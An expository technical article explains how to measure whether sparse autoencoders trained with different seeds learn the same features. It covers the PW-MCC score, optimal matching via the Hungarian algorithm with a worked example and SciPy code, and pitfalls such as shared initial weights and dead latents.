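# Measuring feature stability across sparse autoencoder training runs

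## What it means for two sparse autoencoders to learn the same features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internals, use SAEs because many of these directions have a recognisable meaning. For example, one is active on the word "yellow" and another on talk of fingerprints and forensics. Training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. Two SAEs trained on the same model and text corpus, with the same settings except for the seed, can end up with different sets of directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists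 this instability among the failure modes of SAEs.

Measuring how much two sets of features differ requires a definition of when they are the same, and more than one definition is reasonable.

### From activation vector to reconstruction

A language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of numbers and updates that vector layer by layer. The vector at a chosen layer is called the activation vector $x$. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, $x$ has 2,304 entries. A single entry tends to respond to several unrelated things, so inspecting entries one at a time is not very informative. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that the network represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, each as its own direction, and that only a few of them are active on any one input. If that is right, it should be possible to write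 every activation vector as a short sum of directions from a large enough set.

An SAE looks for such a set. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each row of $W_{enc}$, adds a bias, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. This gives the sparse code $f(x)$, which is a long vector. The decoder multiplies each non-zero entry of $f(x)$ by the corresponding column of $W_{dec}$, then sums the results and adds a bias to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

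A latent consists of one row of the encoder and the matching column of the decoder. The row determines when the latent fires and how strongly, and the column is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, reserve the word "feature" for the concept that a latent may represent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a good reason for this distinction, which is that researchers are still trying to establish that a latent corresponds to one of the model's features. The decoder columns form the dictionary, and the number of columns is the dictionary's width. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, used a width of 65,536 on Gemma-2-2B, which is about 28 directions for every dimension of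 $x$.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small over a large number of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. $S$ penalizes codes that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Because there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of columns produce a given $x$, and only the sparsity penalty narrows them down. Neither term depends on what the features mean or on what another training run learned.

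Some latents stop firing during training. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE with countermeasures. Dead latents complicate comparisons between dictionaries because each one still occupies a column, even though that column contributes to no reconstruction.

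### How the variants enforce sparsity

The common variants share this form and differ mostly in $\sigma$ and $S$. The Standard SAE uses a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent activations. L1 penalises the size of activations as well as their number, so the SAE systematically underestimates them. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a single latent whose correct activation is 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss at activation $f$ is $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is smallest at $f = 1/2$. The paper's Gated SAE uses one path in the encoder to determine whether a latent fires and another to determine how strongly, and applies the sparsity penalty only to the first.

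*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent a learned threshold, set activations below it to zero, and directly penalise the number of active latents. A TopK SAE needs no such penalty because it keeps only the $k$ largest latent activations for each input and zeroes the rest. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs instead, so the average is $k$ per input, but one input may use a single latent and another more than eighty.

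Matryoshka SAEs change the reconstruction term instead of the sparsity rule. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use BatchTopK for sparsity in their language-model experiments. The first few latents have to reconstruct the input on their own, as does a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. This pushes general concepts towards the front of the dictionary and specialised ones towards the back.

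### Why latent 512 need not match latent 512

Suppose one takes a trained SAE and shuffles its latents, moving the rows of the encoder (with their biases) and the columns of the decoder in the same way. In symbols, let $P$ be a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column. The new encoder is $P^\top W_{enc}$ with bias $P^\top b_{enc}$, and the new decoder is $W_{dec}P$. The code comes out as $P^\top f(x)$, the same numbers in a new order, and since $PP^\top$ is the identity,

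$$W_{dec}P\,P^\top f(x) = W_{dec}\,f(x).$$

Reordering an SAE's latents, along with their weights, leaves the reconstruction unchanged for every input. Sparsity is also unchanged, because ReLU acts on each latent separately and TopK selects the largest activations regardless of position, so the loss stays the same. For an SAE with 16,384 latents, the number of equivalent orderings has more than 60,000 digits. The ordering a run arrives at depends on its random starting weights, so the latents in position 512 of two runs have no particular relation to each other. Comparing latents position by position would show almost no agreement even between an SAE and a shuffled copy of itself. Paulo and Belrose use this thought experiment to argue that any comparison has to begin by matching latents.

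Matryoshka SAEs are a partial exception. Moving a latent from the front group to the back changes their loss, so position carries some information, though only coarse information. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nesting keeps early features general but doesn't guarantee that the same ones appear in every run.

The latents of a ReLU SAE can also be rescaled without changing its output. One can multiply a latent's encoder row and bias by a positive number $s$ and divide its decoder column by $s$. Without a constraint, L1 training would therefore make activations tiny and decoder columns huge, which lowers the penalty without making anything sparser. The usual remedy is to fix every decoder column at length 1. Song and colleagues instead multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its column, so that rescaling no longer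 changes the penalty. (In a TopK SAE, rescaling can change the output because it affects which activations are largest.) In all of these cases the length of a column is a convention, so one should compare columns by direction.

### Strong feature consistency

The standard measure of whether two vectors point the same way is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\langle u, v\rangle}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}$$

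Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones, regardless of their lengths. Unlike in two or three dimensions, random directions in high-dimensional spaces are usually almost perpendicular. In 2,304 dimensions, their cosine similarity typically has a magnitude of around $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.02. A similarity of 0.7, a common cut-off for matching two latents, is therefore far higher than a random pair would give, even though it corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees.

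With this in hand, Song and colleagues define strong feature consistency. Write $A$ and $A'$ for the dictionaries of two runs. They are equivalent if

$$A' = A P D$$

where $P$ is a permutation matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal. In words, one can turn either dictionary into the other by reordering its columns and rescaling each of them. If $A$ has columns $a_1, a_2, a_3$, then a dictionary with columns $2a_3, a_1, 5a_2$ counts as the same dictionary. One with columns $a_1, a_2, a_1 + a_3$ does not.

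The definition matches the symmetries of the SAE closely but not exactly. It allows negative entries in $D$, so a column and its opposite count as equivalent. This is permissive for latents whose activations are never negative, because adding a direction to the model's activations is a different intervention from subtracting it. The definition also ignores the encoder, so it can treat two latents as equivalent when they write the same direction but fire under different conditions.

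Two real training runs never match exactly, so they would always fail the definition if it were taken literally. We therefore need a score for how close they come to meeting it, such as PW-MCC, which averages the absolute cosine similarities under the best one-to-one matching of the two dictionaries.

### Weaker kinds of sameness

One could instead call two latents the same if they fire on the same tokens, even if their decoder columns differ. The two criteria probably agree much of the time. Song and colleagues report that matched latents with similar decoder columns also behave similarly across runs. However, their plots compare how often each latent in a pair fires, and two latents can fire equally often on entirely different tokens.

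Under another definition, two latents are equivalent if removing or amplifying either one changes the language model's output in the same way. This is arguably the closest to what users of SAEs care about. But checking it takes a lot of compute, because it requires running interventions on the model for a great many latents, whereas comparing dictionaries requires only the weights.

Under the weakest notion in use, two runs learn the same features if groups of their latents span the same subspace. Suppose one run learns two perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1, and another learns $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$. Every cosine between a direction from one run and a direction from the other is about 0.71 in absolute value, so no direction recurs exactly. But both pairs span the same plane, so they can express the same activations. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*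 (2026) argues that something like this happens in practice, with subspaces recurring where individual features do not. The comparison is only meaningful for small groups of latents, because a whole dictionary with many more columns than dimensions will normally span the entire space, and any two dictionaries that do so agree trivially.

### Why it matters, and two readings

Many uses of SAEs assume that the latents are not accidents of one training run. Researchers label an SAE's latents and publish them for others to build on. They also trace circuits, which are accounts of how particular features combine to produce a behaviour, and find steering directions, which are vectors that push the model towards a behaviour when added to the activations. If an SAE trained with a second seed has no matching latent, the label, circuit or direction may have no counterpart in it. The more ambitious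 hope that Paulo and Belrose point to, of listing all of a model's features and checking from the list that it will never lie, presupposes a single correct list.

How much instability matters depends on the claim being made about a feature. If steering along a direction changes the model's behaviour, it does so whether or not another run finds that direction. But instability weakens the further claim that the direction is one of the units in which the model computes. A convincing label is not enough to support that claim, because automatic labelling methods can produce plausible explanations even in random settings, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* notes.

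It is not hard to see how two good dictionaries could differ. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues describe an SAE with 300 latents in which one latent fires on female words and names, "Lily" included. In a version with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent goes silent on "Lily", because a separate latent has taken over that name. These two SAEs differ in width and not just in seed, but the example shows that the same activations admit more than one sparse description. (Such takeovers, which researchers call feature absorption, are probably not the main cause of seed dependence. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of them in their own SAEs, while cautioning that the available test may not suit the part of the network they studied.)

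Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features should be treated as a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space, not as a universal inventory of what the model uses. The SAE loss has many local optima, and different starting points lead to different ones. They see finding features as dividing the space into useful categories, which can be divided further, and they see no reason to expect a unique way of doing this. Still, they were surprised by how little the optima had in common.

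Song and colleagues think it is too early to give up on consistency. They grant that perfect agreement on every feature is unrealistic, but argue that the right architecture and training choices can make features highly consistent, and that researchers should report consistency as routinely as reconstruction error and sparsity. They argue that even a merely pragmatic decomposition is more useful to science if its parts are stable. They answer the objection that circuits and higher-level concepts matter more than individual features by arguing that a circuit is hard to validate when the features used to describe it change from run to run. They do not claim that consistency is enough, since a dictionary can recur in every run and still support explanations that misdescribe the model.

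The two positions are less directly opposed than they sound, because one could accept that no dictionary is uniquely correct and still want training methods that reliably arrive at the same one. The evidence conflicts more sharply. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, while Song and colleagues found the reverse.

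## Training the runs and computing PW-MCC

A PW-MCC score compares the decoders of two trained SAEs. Mistakes in the training runs are easy to miss because the score looks plausible whether or not the runs were independent.

### What to hold fixed

The runs should differ only in their random seed. They should share the language model, the point in the model where activations are collected, the training text, and the SAE's architecture, width, sparsity setting and training length. When Paulo and Belrose varied some of these settings one at a time, a larger width or a larger $k$ lowered the overlap between seeds, and longer training raised it. If two runs differ in one of these settings as well as in the seed, their score reflects both differences.

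Holding the language model fixed means using the same trained weights, not just the same design. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation, trained from several seeds. It trains three SAEs on each network and compares only SAEs trained on the same network. Two networks with different seeds may well represent the same things in different directions, so a low score between their SAEs would not be evidence about SAE training.

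The two groups whose findings conflict chose quite different set-ups:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues, smaller model | Song and colleagues, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-160M | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
| Source of activations | output of the sixth MLP | residual stream after layer 8 | residual stream after layer 12 |
| Width | 32,768 | 16,384 | 65,536 |
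| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million | 500 million |
| Runs per configuration | 9 | 3 | 2 |

Pythia-160M is a small open language model. The residual stream is the vector that every layer adds to, and an MLP is one of the blocks that add to it. The first column is Paulo and Belrose's main experiment, and they also trained SAEs on three other models. Both groups used text from the Pile, a large public corpus, but almost everything else differs. For example, training length differs by a factor of 16 between the two Pythia experiments.

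Training length needs particular care because PW-MCC can still be changing when training stops. Song and colleagues computed it throughout training on Pythia-160M, and it rose steadily for all seven architectures they tried. For BatchTopK, it was still rising when training ended after about 244,000 steps. Computing PW-MCC at several checkpoints takes only CPU time and shows whether it has levelled off.

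### What the seed changes

Besides the starting weights, the order of the training text usually depends on a random seed, as does any step that restarts dead latents. If a single seed controls all of these, two runs with different seeds differ in several ways at once.

Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs on the same data in the same order and varied only the initial weights. Song and colleagues describe their runs as differing only in their initialisation seeds, but do not say whether the order of the text changed. It is defensible to vary only the weights, which isolates the effect of the starting point, or to vary the order too, which comes closer to what would happen if another laboratory repeated the training.

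Changing the data order but keeping the same starting weights is a much easier test of stability, and the scores can be very high. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) retrained SAEs for eight layers of PaliGemma 2, a Google model that takes images and text, with a new seed and a new data order. Latents at the same position in the two runs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.93, and over 99.5% of latents had their best match at their own position.

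The paper's runs almost certainly started from the same weights, because more than 16,000 of the 16,384 latents had their best match at their own position in the other run. The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so if the starting weights were independent, a latent's best match would be equally likely to be at any position, and the expected number at their own position would be $16{,}384 \times \frac{1}{16{,}384} = 1$. If the runs did share starting weights, the 0.93 shows how little the data order matters from a given start, but it isn't evidence that independent runs would agree.

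By the same reasoning, counting the matched latents that share a position is a quick test for any pair of runs. The count should be around one at any width, or slightly more for Matryoshka SAEs, where position carries some information. A count in the hundreds means the runs share a starting point.

### The shared-initialisation trap

Published SAEs can share initial weights without their users knowing. Many researchers use Gemma Scope, a large open collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose report, from personal communication with DeepMind's interpretability team, that every SAE in the collection began from the same random seed. If so, two Gemma Scope SAEs of the same shape would begin with the same weights, even if they were trained on different layers.

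*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2025) matched features between SAEs on different layers of Gemma 2 by minimising the squared difference between the SAEs' parameters, and concluded that features persist over several layers. Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depends on the SAEs' shared seed, but they ran no experiment to check. Some persistence would be unsurprising anyway, since each layer only adds to the residual stream. Measuring how much of the agreement comes from Gemma and how much from the common starting weights would require new SAEs trained with separate seeds.

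*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. The paper examines archetypal SAEs, which force each decoder column to stay close to a weighted average of real activation vectors. Their stability across runs had been the main argument for them. However, they also start from k-means centroids, which are the centres of clusters in the data, and every run starts from the same ones. The paper gave an ordinary TopK SAE this starting point and no other part of the archetypal method. It measured stability with a matching-based distance, on which lower values mean more similar dictionaries:

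| | DINOv2 (a vision model) | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK SAE, fixed k-means start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The ordinary SAE with the fixed start was much more stable than the archetypal SAE. So the shared start is enough to produce the stability, and the constraint seems to reduce it. K-means may still be a good way to begin training. To test that fairly, one would recompute the centroids for each run, from a new random start or a different sample of the data, and check whether the dictionaries still agreed.

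Starting runs from the same weights raises PW-MCC because the starting weights largely determine which of the loss's many local optima a run reaches. Dead latents raise it further. A latent that never fires gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so its decoder column stays close to its initial value. These columns match almost perfectly across runs that share a start, but poorly across runs with independent starts.

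The remedy is to give each run its own initial weights and save them, so that anyone can confirm that the dictionaries were no more similar before training than random directions.

### How many runs

In Song and colleagues' experience, two or three runs are enough to estimate a configuration's mean PW-MCC stably. They report no experiment to support this, but it is plausible because each score already averages over thousands of matched latents.

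$r$ runs give $r(r-1)/2$ pairs to compare, so the nine runs in Paulo and Belrose's main experiment give 36. The pair scores are not independent, because pairs share runs. With three runs, for example, one bad run lowers two of the three scores. A standard error that treats the 36 scores as independent will therefore be too small. Two runs give a single score and no estimate of the spread, so three is a sensible minimum if the budget allows it. Questions about individual latents, such as how often a particular one recurs, need more runs than an average over the whole dictionary does.

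Training takes most of the compute. Song and colleagues' SAEs each took up to two days to train on one A100, a data-centre GPU. On Pythia-160M they tried seven architectures at six sparsity settings with three seeds each, for a total of 126 runs. They call for routine reporting of PW-MCC in papers that propose SAE methods and for SAEs that other people will reuse. For a one-off application, they accept that longer training or a wider search over settings may be a better use of compute, in which case the study should list the missing score as a limitation.

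### From two decoders to one score

Let $A$ and $B$ be the decoders of two runs, with columns $a_i$ and $b_j$. The computation has five steps:

1. Divide every column by its length.
2. Compute the absolute cosine similarity of every column of $A$ with every column of $B$. After step 1 this is a single matrix product, $C = |A^\top B|$, with the absolute value taken entry by entry.
3. Find the one-to-one matching of rows to columns that has the largest total similarity.
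4. Average the similarities of the matched pairs.
5. Repeat for every pair of runs and average the results.

Steps 1 to 4 compute the Mean Correlation Coefficient, or MCC:

$$\mathrm{MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{n} \max_{M \in \mathcal{M}_n(A,B)} \sum_{(i,j)\in M} \frac{|\langle a_i, b_j\rangle|}{\|a_i\|_2\,\|b_j\|_2}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_n(A,B)$ is the set of all one-to-one matchings with $n$ pairs, and $n = \min(d_A, d_B)$ is the smaller of the two widths. PW-MCC is the MCC of two learned dictionaries of equal width, so that $n$ is simply the number of latents. With a known true dictionary in place of $B$, the same formula gives GT-MCC. For $r$ runs with decoders $A^{(1)}, \dots, A^{(r)}$, step 5 gives

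$$\frac{2}{r(r-1)} \sum_{s<t} \mathrm{MCC}\big(A^{(s)}, A^{(t)}\big).$$

Song and colleagues took the MCC from independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for separating mixed signals. In the standard illustration, several people talk in a room with several microphones, and each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices. The goal of ICA is to recover both the voices and the weights from the recordings alone. It cannot recover the order of the voices, because the recordings contain no information about order. It also cannot recover their scale or sign, because doubling a voice and halving its weights, or flipping the sign of both, leaves the recordings unchanged. Testing an ICA method against known voices therefore requires a score that ignores order, scale and sign. The MCC ignores order by matching, scale by dividing by lengths, and sign by taking the absolute value.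 Strong feature consistency allows the same three differences.

The word "correlation" is a little misleading when applied to decoders, because cosine similarity equals Pearson correlation only if the entries of each vector average to zero, and the entries of decoder columns need not do so. The abbreviation MCC is also ambiguous. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), it stands for mean coefficient correlation, which the paper computes by matching latents by their decoder columns, then correlating the activations of each matched pair across many inputs. This measures something different from the MCC of Song and colleagues. *Beyond SAEs* calls its decoder-based score decoder cosine similarity (DCS).

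Papers also differ on whether to use signed or absolute cosine similarities. *PhysSAE* matches on signed similarities, as do Paulo and Belrose, so opposite vectors count as maximally different. For the same two dictionaries, the signed score is never higher than the absolute score, because a signed similarity never exceeds its absolute value.

The choice of $n$ matters when the widths differ. If $A$ has 16,384 columns and $B$ has 65,536, then 49,152 columns of $B$ have no partner and do not affect the score. If $B$ contains every column of $A$ along with 49,152 unrelated ones, the MCC is exactly 1. For dictionaries of different widths, the score therefore measures how much of the smaller one appears in the larger one rather than agreement between the two.

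### A three-latent example

Suppose two runs have three latents each, and the absolute cosine similarities are as follows:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| $a_2$ | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| $a_3$ | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Greedy matching repeatedly pairs the two most similar remaining latents. The largest entry is 0.95, so $a_1$ goes with $b_1$. The largest remaining entry is 0.50, which pairs $a_2$ with $b_2$, leaving $a_3$ and $b_3$ with 0.40. The mean is $(0.95 + 0.50 + 0.40)/3 = 0.617$.

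There are only six possible matchings, so one can check them all:

| Partners of $a_1, a_2, a_3$ | Total | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| $b_1, b_2, b_3$ (greedy) | 1.85 | 0.617 |
| $b_1, b_3, b_2$ | 1.40 | 0.467 |
| $b_2, b_1, b_3$ | 2.22 | 0.740 |
| $b_2, b_3, b_1$ | 1.25 | 0.417 |
| $b_3, b_1, b_2$ | 1.27 | 0.423 |
| $b_3, b_2, b_1$ | 0.75 | 0.250 |

The best matching assigns $a_1$ to $b_2$ and $a_2$ to $b_1$, and it scores 0.74. Compared with the greedy matching, it scores 0.05 lower on $a_1$ and 0.42 higher on $a_2$. The greedy method misses this matching because it fixes the first pair without checking which partners that leaves for the other latents.

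### Finding the best matching with prices

Checking every matching soon becomes impossible, since even ten latents have more than 3.6 million matchings. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best matching without checking them all, and one can understand it in terms of prices.

Give each row $i$ a price $u_i$ and each column $j$ a price $v_j$, which may be negative. The prices must satisfy one condition, which is that in every cell, the row price and the column price together are at least as large as the similarity:

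$$u_i + v_j \ge C_{ij}$$

Now take any one-to-one matching, and write $\pi(i)$ for the column that it assigns to row $i$. It uses each row once and each column once. Adding up the condition over its cells therefore uses every price exactly once:

$$\sum_i C_{i\pi(i)} \;\le\; \sum_i u_i + \sum_j v_j$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the matching, so any set of valid prices gives an upper limit on the total of every matching. A matching whose total equals that limit therefore has the highest possible total.

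In the example, a simple way to get valid prices is to set each row's price to its largest entry and every column's price to zero. The row prices are then 0.95, 0.92 and 0.40, and the limit is 2.27. (Divided by three, this is 0.757, the score one would get by letting each $a_i$ take its nearest neighbour even if partners repeat.)

A matching can reach the limit only if the prices add up to exactly the similarity in every cell it uses. Three cells currently qualify: $a_1$ with $b_1$, $a_2$ with $b_1$, and $a_3$ with $b_3$. They do not contain a complete matching, because $a_1$ and $a_2$ can each be matched only with $b_1$, and no cell in column $b_2$ qualifies.

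The label of $b_2$ is higher than necessary, because the label sums in its column exceed the similarities by 0.05, 0.42 and 0.15. If we lower it by the smallest of these, 0.05, the condition still holds and the cell for $a_1$ and $b_2$ becomes exact. Now $a_1$ can switch to $b_2$, which frees $b_1$ for $a_2$.

The final row prices are $(0.95, 0.92, 0.40)$ and the final column prices are $(0, -0.05, 0)$. Each cell below shows the similarity, followed by the sum of the two prices:

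| | $b_1$, price 0 | $b_2$, price −0.05 | $b_3$, price 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$, price 0.95 | 0.95 ≤ 0.95 | 0.90 ≤ 0.90 | 0.10 ≤ 0.95 |
| $a_2$, price 0.92 | 0.92 ≤ 0.92 | 0.50 ≤ 0.87 | 0.20 ≤ 0.92 |
| $a_3$, price 0.40 | 0.15 ≤ 0.40 | 0.25 ≤ 0.35 | 0.40 ≤ 0.40 |

The condition holds in all nine cells, so no matching can total more than $0.95 + 0.92 + 0.40 - 0.05 = 2.22$. The matching found above totals $0.90 + 0.92 + 0.40 = 2.22$, so it is optimal. This proof uses only the nine comparisons in the table, not the list of six matchings.

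On larger problems the algorithm repeats the same two steps. It first extends the matching through exact cells, reassigning earlier partners where that helps, until an unmatched column is stuck. It then collects all the columns and rows reachable from that column through exact cells and existing pairs, and lowers the dual values of those columns and raises those of the rows by the smallest equal amount that creates a new exact cell. The group always has one more column than it has rows, so the limit falls each time. Adding one pair takes on the order of $n^2$ operations, and there are $n$ pairs, so the total grows as $n^3$.

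### Computing cost and software

Both memory and time grow quickly with width. The matrix $C$ has $n^2$ entries, and each takes four bytes in single precision (float32).

| Width | Size of $C$ in float32 | Matching work, relative to 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1.1 GB | 1 |
| 32,768 | 4.3 GB | 8 |
| 65,536 | 17 GB | 64 |
| 131,072 | 69 GB | 512 |

A double-precision solver needs twice the memory. The last column is calculated from the cubic bound, but actual running times also depend on the values in the matrix. At a width of 65,536, one PW-MCC computation took Song and colleagues a few hours on a multi-core CPU, which they give as the reason for using only two seeds on Gemma-2-2B. According to the README of Paulo and Belrose's code, EleutherAI's *sae_overlap* (2024), alignment is fast below 32,000 latents and slow at the other sizes, so the repository includes the finished matchings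 for download. A few hours of CPU time is still little compared with what training another SAE takes, but matching becomes a burden when there are many runs, since nine runs form 36 pairs.

Forming $C$ for Gemma-2-2B at a width of 65,536 takes about $10^{13}$ multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in seconds.

Paulo and Belrose solved the matching with `linear_sum_assignment`, a function in the Python library SciPy. A complete PW-MCC computation for one pair of runs is short:

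```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.optimize import linear_sum_assignment

def matched_similarities(A, B):      # one latent per column
    A = A / np.linalg.norm(A, axis=0)
    B = B / np.linalg.norm(B, axis=0)
    C = np.abs(A.T @ B)
    rows, cols = linear_sum_assignment(C, maximize=True)
    return C[rows, cols]             # the mean of these is PW-MCC
```

The argument `maximize=True` is essential because, according to SciPy's documentation, the function minimises the total by default. Without the argument, the function would return the worst of the six matchings in the three-latent example, giving a score of 0.25. It would do so without any warning, and with real SAEs the low score might be mistaken for instability. Code written before the option existed gets the same result by passing in $-C$.

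The function also accepts rectangular matrices and leaves the extra rows or columns unmatched, as $n = \min(d_A, d_B)$ requires. For matrices with few non-zero entries, the documentation points to a separate solver, `min_weight_full_bipartite_matching`. Keeping only the largest similarities for each latent and using this solver could save memory, but the remaining entries may not contain a complete matching, and if they do, it may not be the best one for the full matrix.

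Current versions of SciPy compute the matching with a modified Jonker–Volgenant algorithm, according to the notes in the function's source file, Clapper and Varoquaux's *_lsap.py*. This algorithm replaced an earlier Hungarian implementation, so papers that report "Hungarian matching" may have used either one. The score is the same because both find the maximum total, but the individual pairs can differ if several matchings tie for it.

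Some SAE libraries store one latent per row instead of one per column, which causes another silent error. With the wrong orientation, the code above would compare the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M's activations instead of the 16,384 latents and still return a number. Checking the shape of $C$ catches this. Another useful check is to run the function on a dictionary and a shuffled copy of it, which should score 1, up to rounding.

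### What to report beside the mean

PW-MCC is a mean, so it doesn't show how the matched similarities are distributed. A PW-MCC of 0.60 could come from a dictionary in which every matched pair has a similarity of 0.60, or from one in which half the pairs are at 0.95 and the other half are at 0.25. In the first case no latent recurs exactly, but in the second case half of the dictionary is reliable and a researcher could find out which half. Real SAEs can resemble the second case. Paulo and Belrose found two separate peaks, one of close matches and one of largely unrelated pairs. A histogram of the matched similarities shows the distribution directly. *PhysSAE* uses a more compact summary, reporting the mean, the median and the shares of matched pairs above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

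The report should list dead latents separately because they can lower the mean. Suppose that 20% of latents are dead and match at 0.10, while the rest match at 0.90. The mean over all latents is $0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.8 \times 0.90 = 0.74$, but over live latents it is 0.90. Both means are valid, since the first describes the whole trained dictionary and the second describes only the latents it uses. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) handles this well by computing its stable fractions over all latents and marking the exceptions as live-only.

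"Dead" also needs a definition. The direct method is to count how often each latent fires on a large sample of text. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses only the weights, and treats a latent as alive if its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.1. The exact threshold hardly matters for that paper's SAEs, because their latents fall into two well-separated groups on this measure. The test takes little compute and catches latents whose weights have shrunk to zero, which would otherwise cause a division by zero in step 1, but it can miss latents that never fire.

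Removing dead latents before the matching usually leaves the two runs with different numbers of latents, so a few live ones in the larger set go unmatched. Removing them afterwards means some live latents may already be matched to dead ones. The two orders can give different scores, so a paper should state which one it used.

The rest of the list is short, and most of it fits in a table caption:

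- the number of runs, their seeds, and whether the seed changed the initial weights, the data order or both, along with the lowest and highest score over the pairs
- both widths, the layer and the type of activation, the sparsity setting and the number of training tokens
- whether the similarities are absolute or signed, and whether they come from decoder vectors, encoder vectors or activations
- the score of random dictionaries of the same size, because even unrelated directions score above zero
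- how the authors chose the configuration. Song and colleagues picked, for each architecture, the setting with the highest final PW-MCC, so their headline figures are the best results of a search. Scoring the chosen setting again on new seeds would remove any advantage due to luck.

Song and colleagues also break the score down by how often latents fire, because a high average can hide instability among rare latents. They assign each matched pair the lower of its two firing rates, so a pair counts as frequent only if both latents fire often.

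None of these additions shows whether matched latents do the same thing in the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) suggests reporting both how many matched pairs have a high decoder cosine and how many pass an output test, which compares the two latents' effects on the model's output. In its experiments on DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. To save compute, the paper suggests first screening out poor pairs with a check at the SAE's own layer.

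## Other ways to match and count features

PW-MCC gives every latent exactly one partner and averages over all the pairs, so it suits comparisons of two whole dictionaries. Counting or identifying the latents that recur requires a different measure. Several exist, so two papers that both report a percentage of shared features may have counted different things.

### Mean maximum cosine similarity

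The simplest alternative drops the one-to-one requirement. Each latent in run $A$ takes its nearest neighbour in run $B$, whether or not another latent has already taken it:

$$\mathrm{MMCS}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{d_A}\sum_{i=1}^{d_A} \max_{j}\, \cos(a_i, b_j)$$

This is the mean maximum cosine similarity. It measures how close a typical latent of $A$ comes to something in $B$.

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) used nearest-neighbour similarity to compare SAEs trained on GPT-2 small with different seeds. They trained some SAEs "end to end", using a loss that rewarded preserving the language model's output instead of reconstructing the activations at one layer. These SAEs learned quite different directions with a new seed, while ordinary L1 SAEs learned similar ones. Braun and colleagues credit a 2022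 report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge with an earlier comparison across seeds.

In the three-latent example, the score from $A$ to $B$ is 0.757, as before. The largest entries of the columns are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, so the score from $B$ to $A$ is 0.75. Both are above the PW-MCC of 0.74. If the dictionaries have equal width and the scores treat signs the same way, neither directional score can be lower than the one-to-one score, because a latent's nearest neighbour is at least as similar as its assigned partner.

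The two directions can differ by much more than this. Suppose each run has four latents, three of the latents in $A$ have a similarity of 0.9 to $b_1$, and every other similarity is 0.1. Then

$$\mathrm{MMCS}(A \to B) = \frac{3(0.9) + 0.1}{4} = 0.70, \qquad \mathrm{MMCS}(B \to A) = \frac{0.9 + 3(0.1)}{4} = 0.30.$$

The one-to-one score is also 0.30, since only one latent of $A$ can be matched to $b_1$. Reporting only the first direction would make these dictionaries look far more alike than they are.

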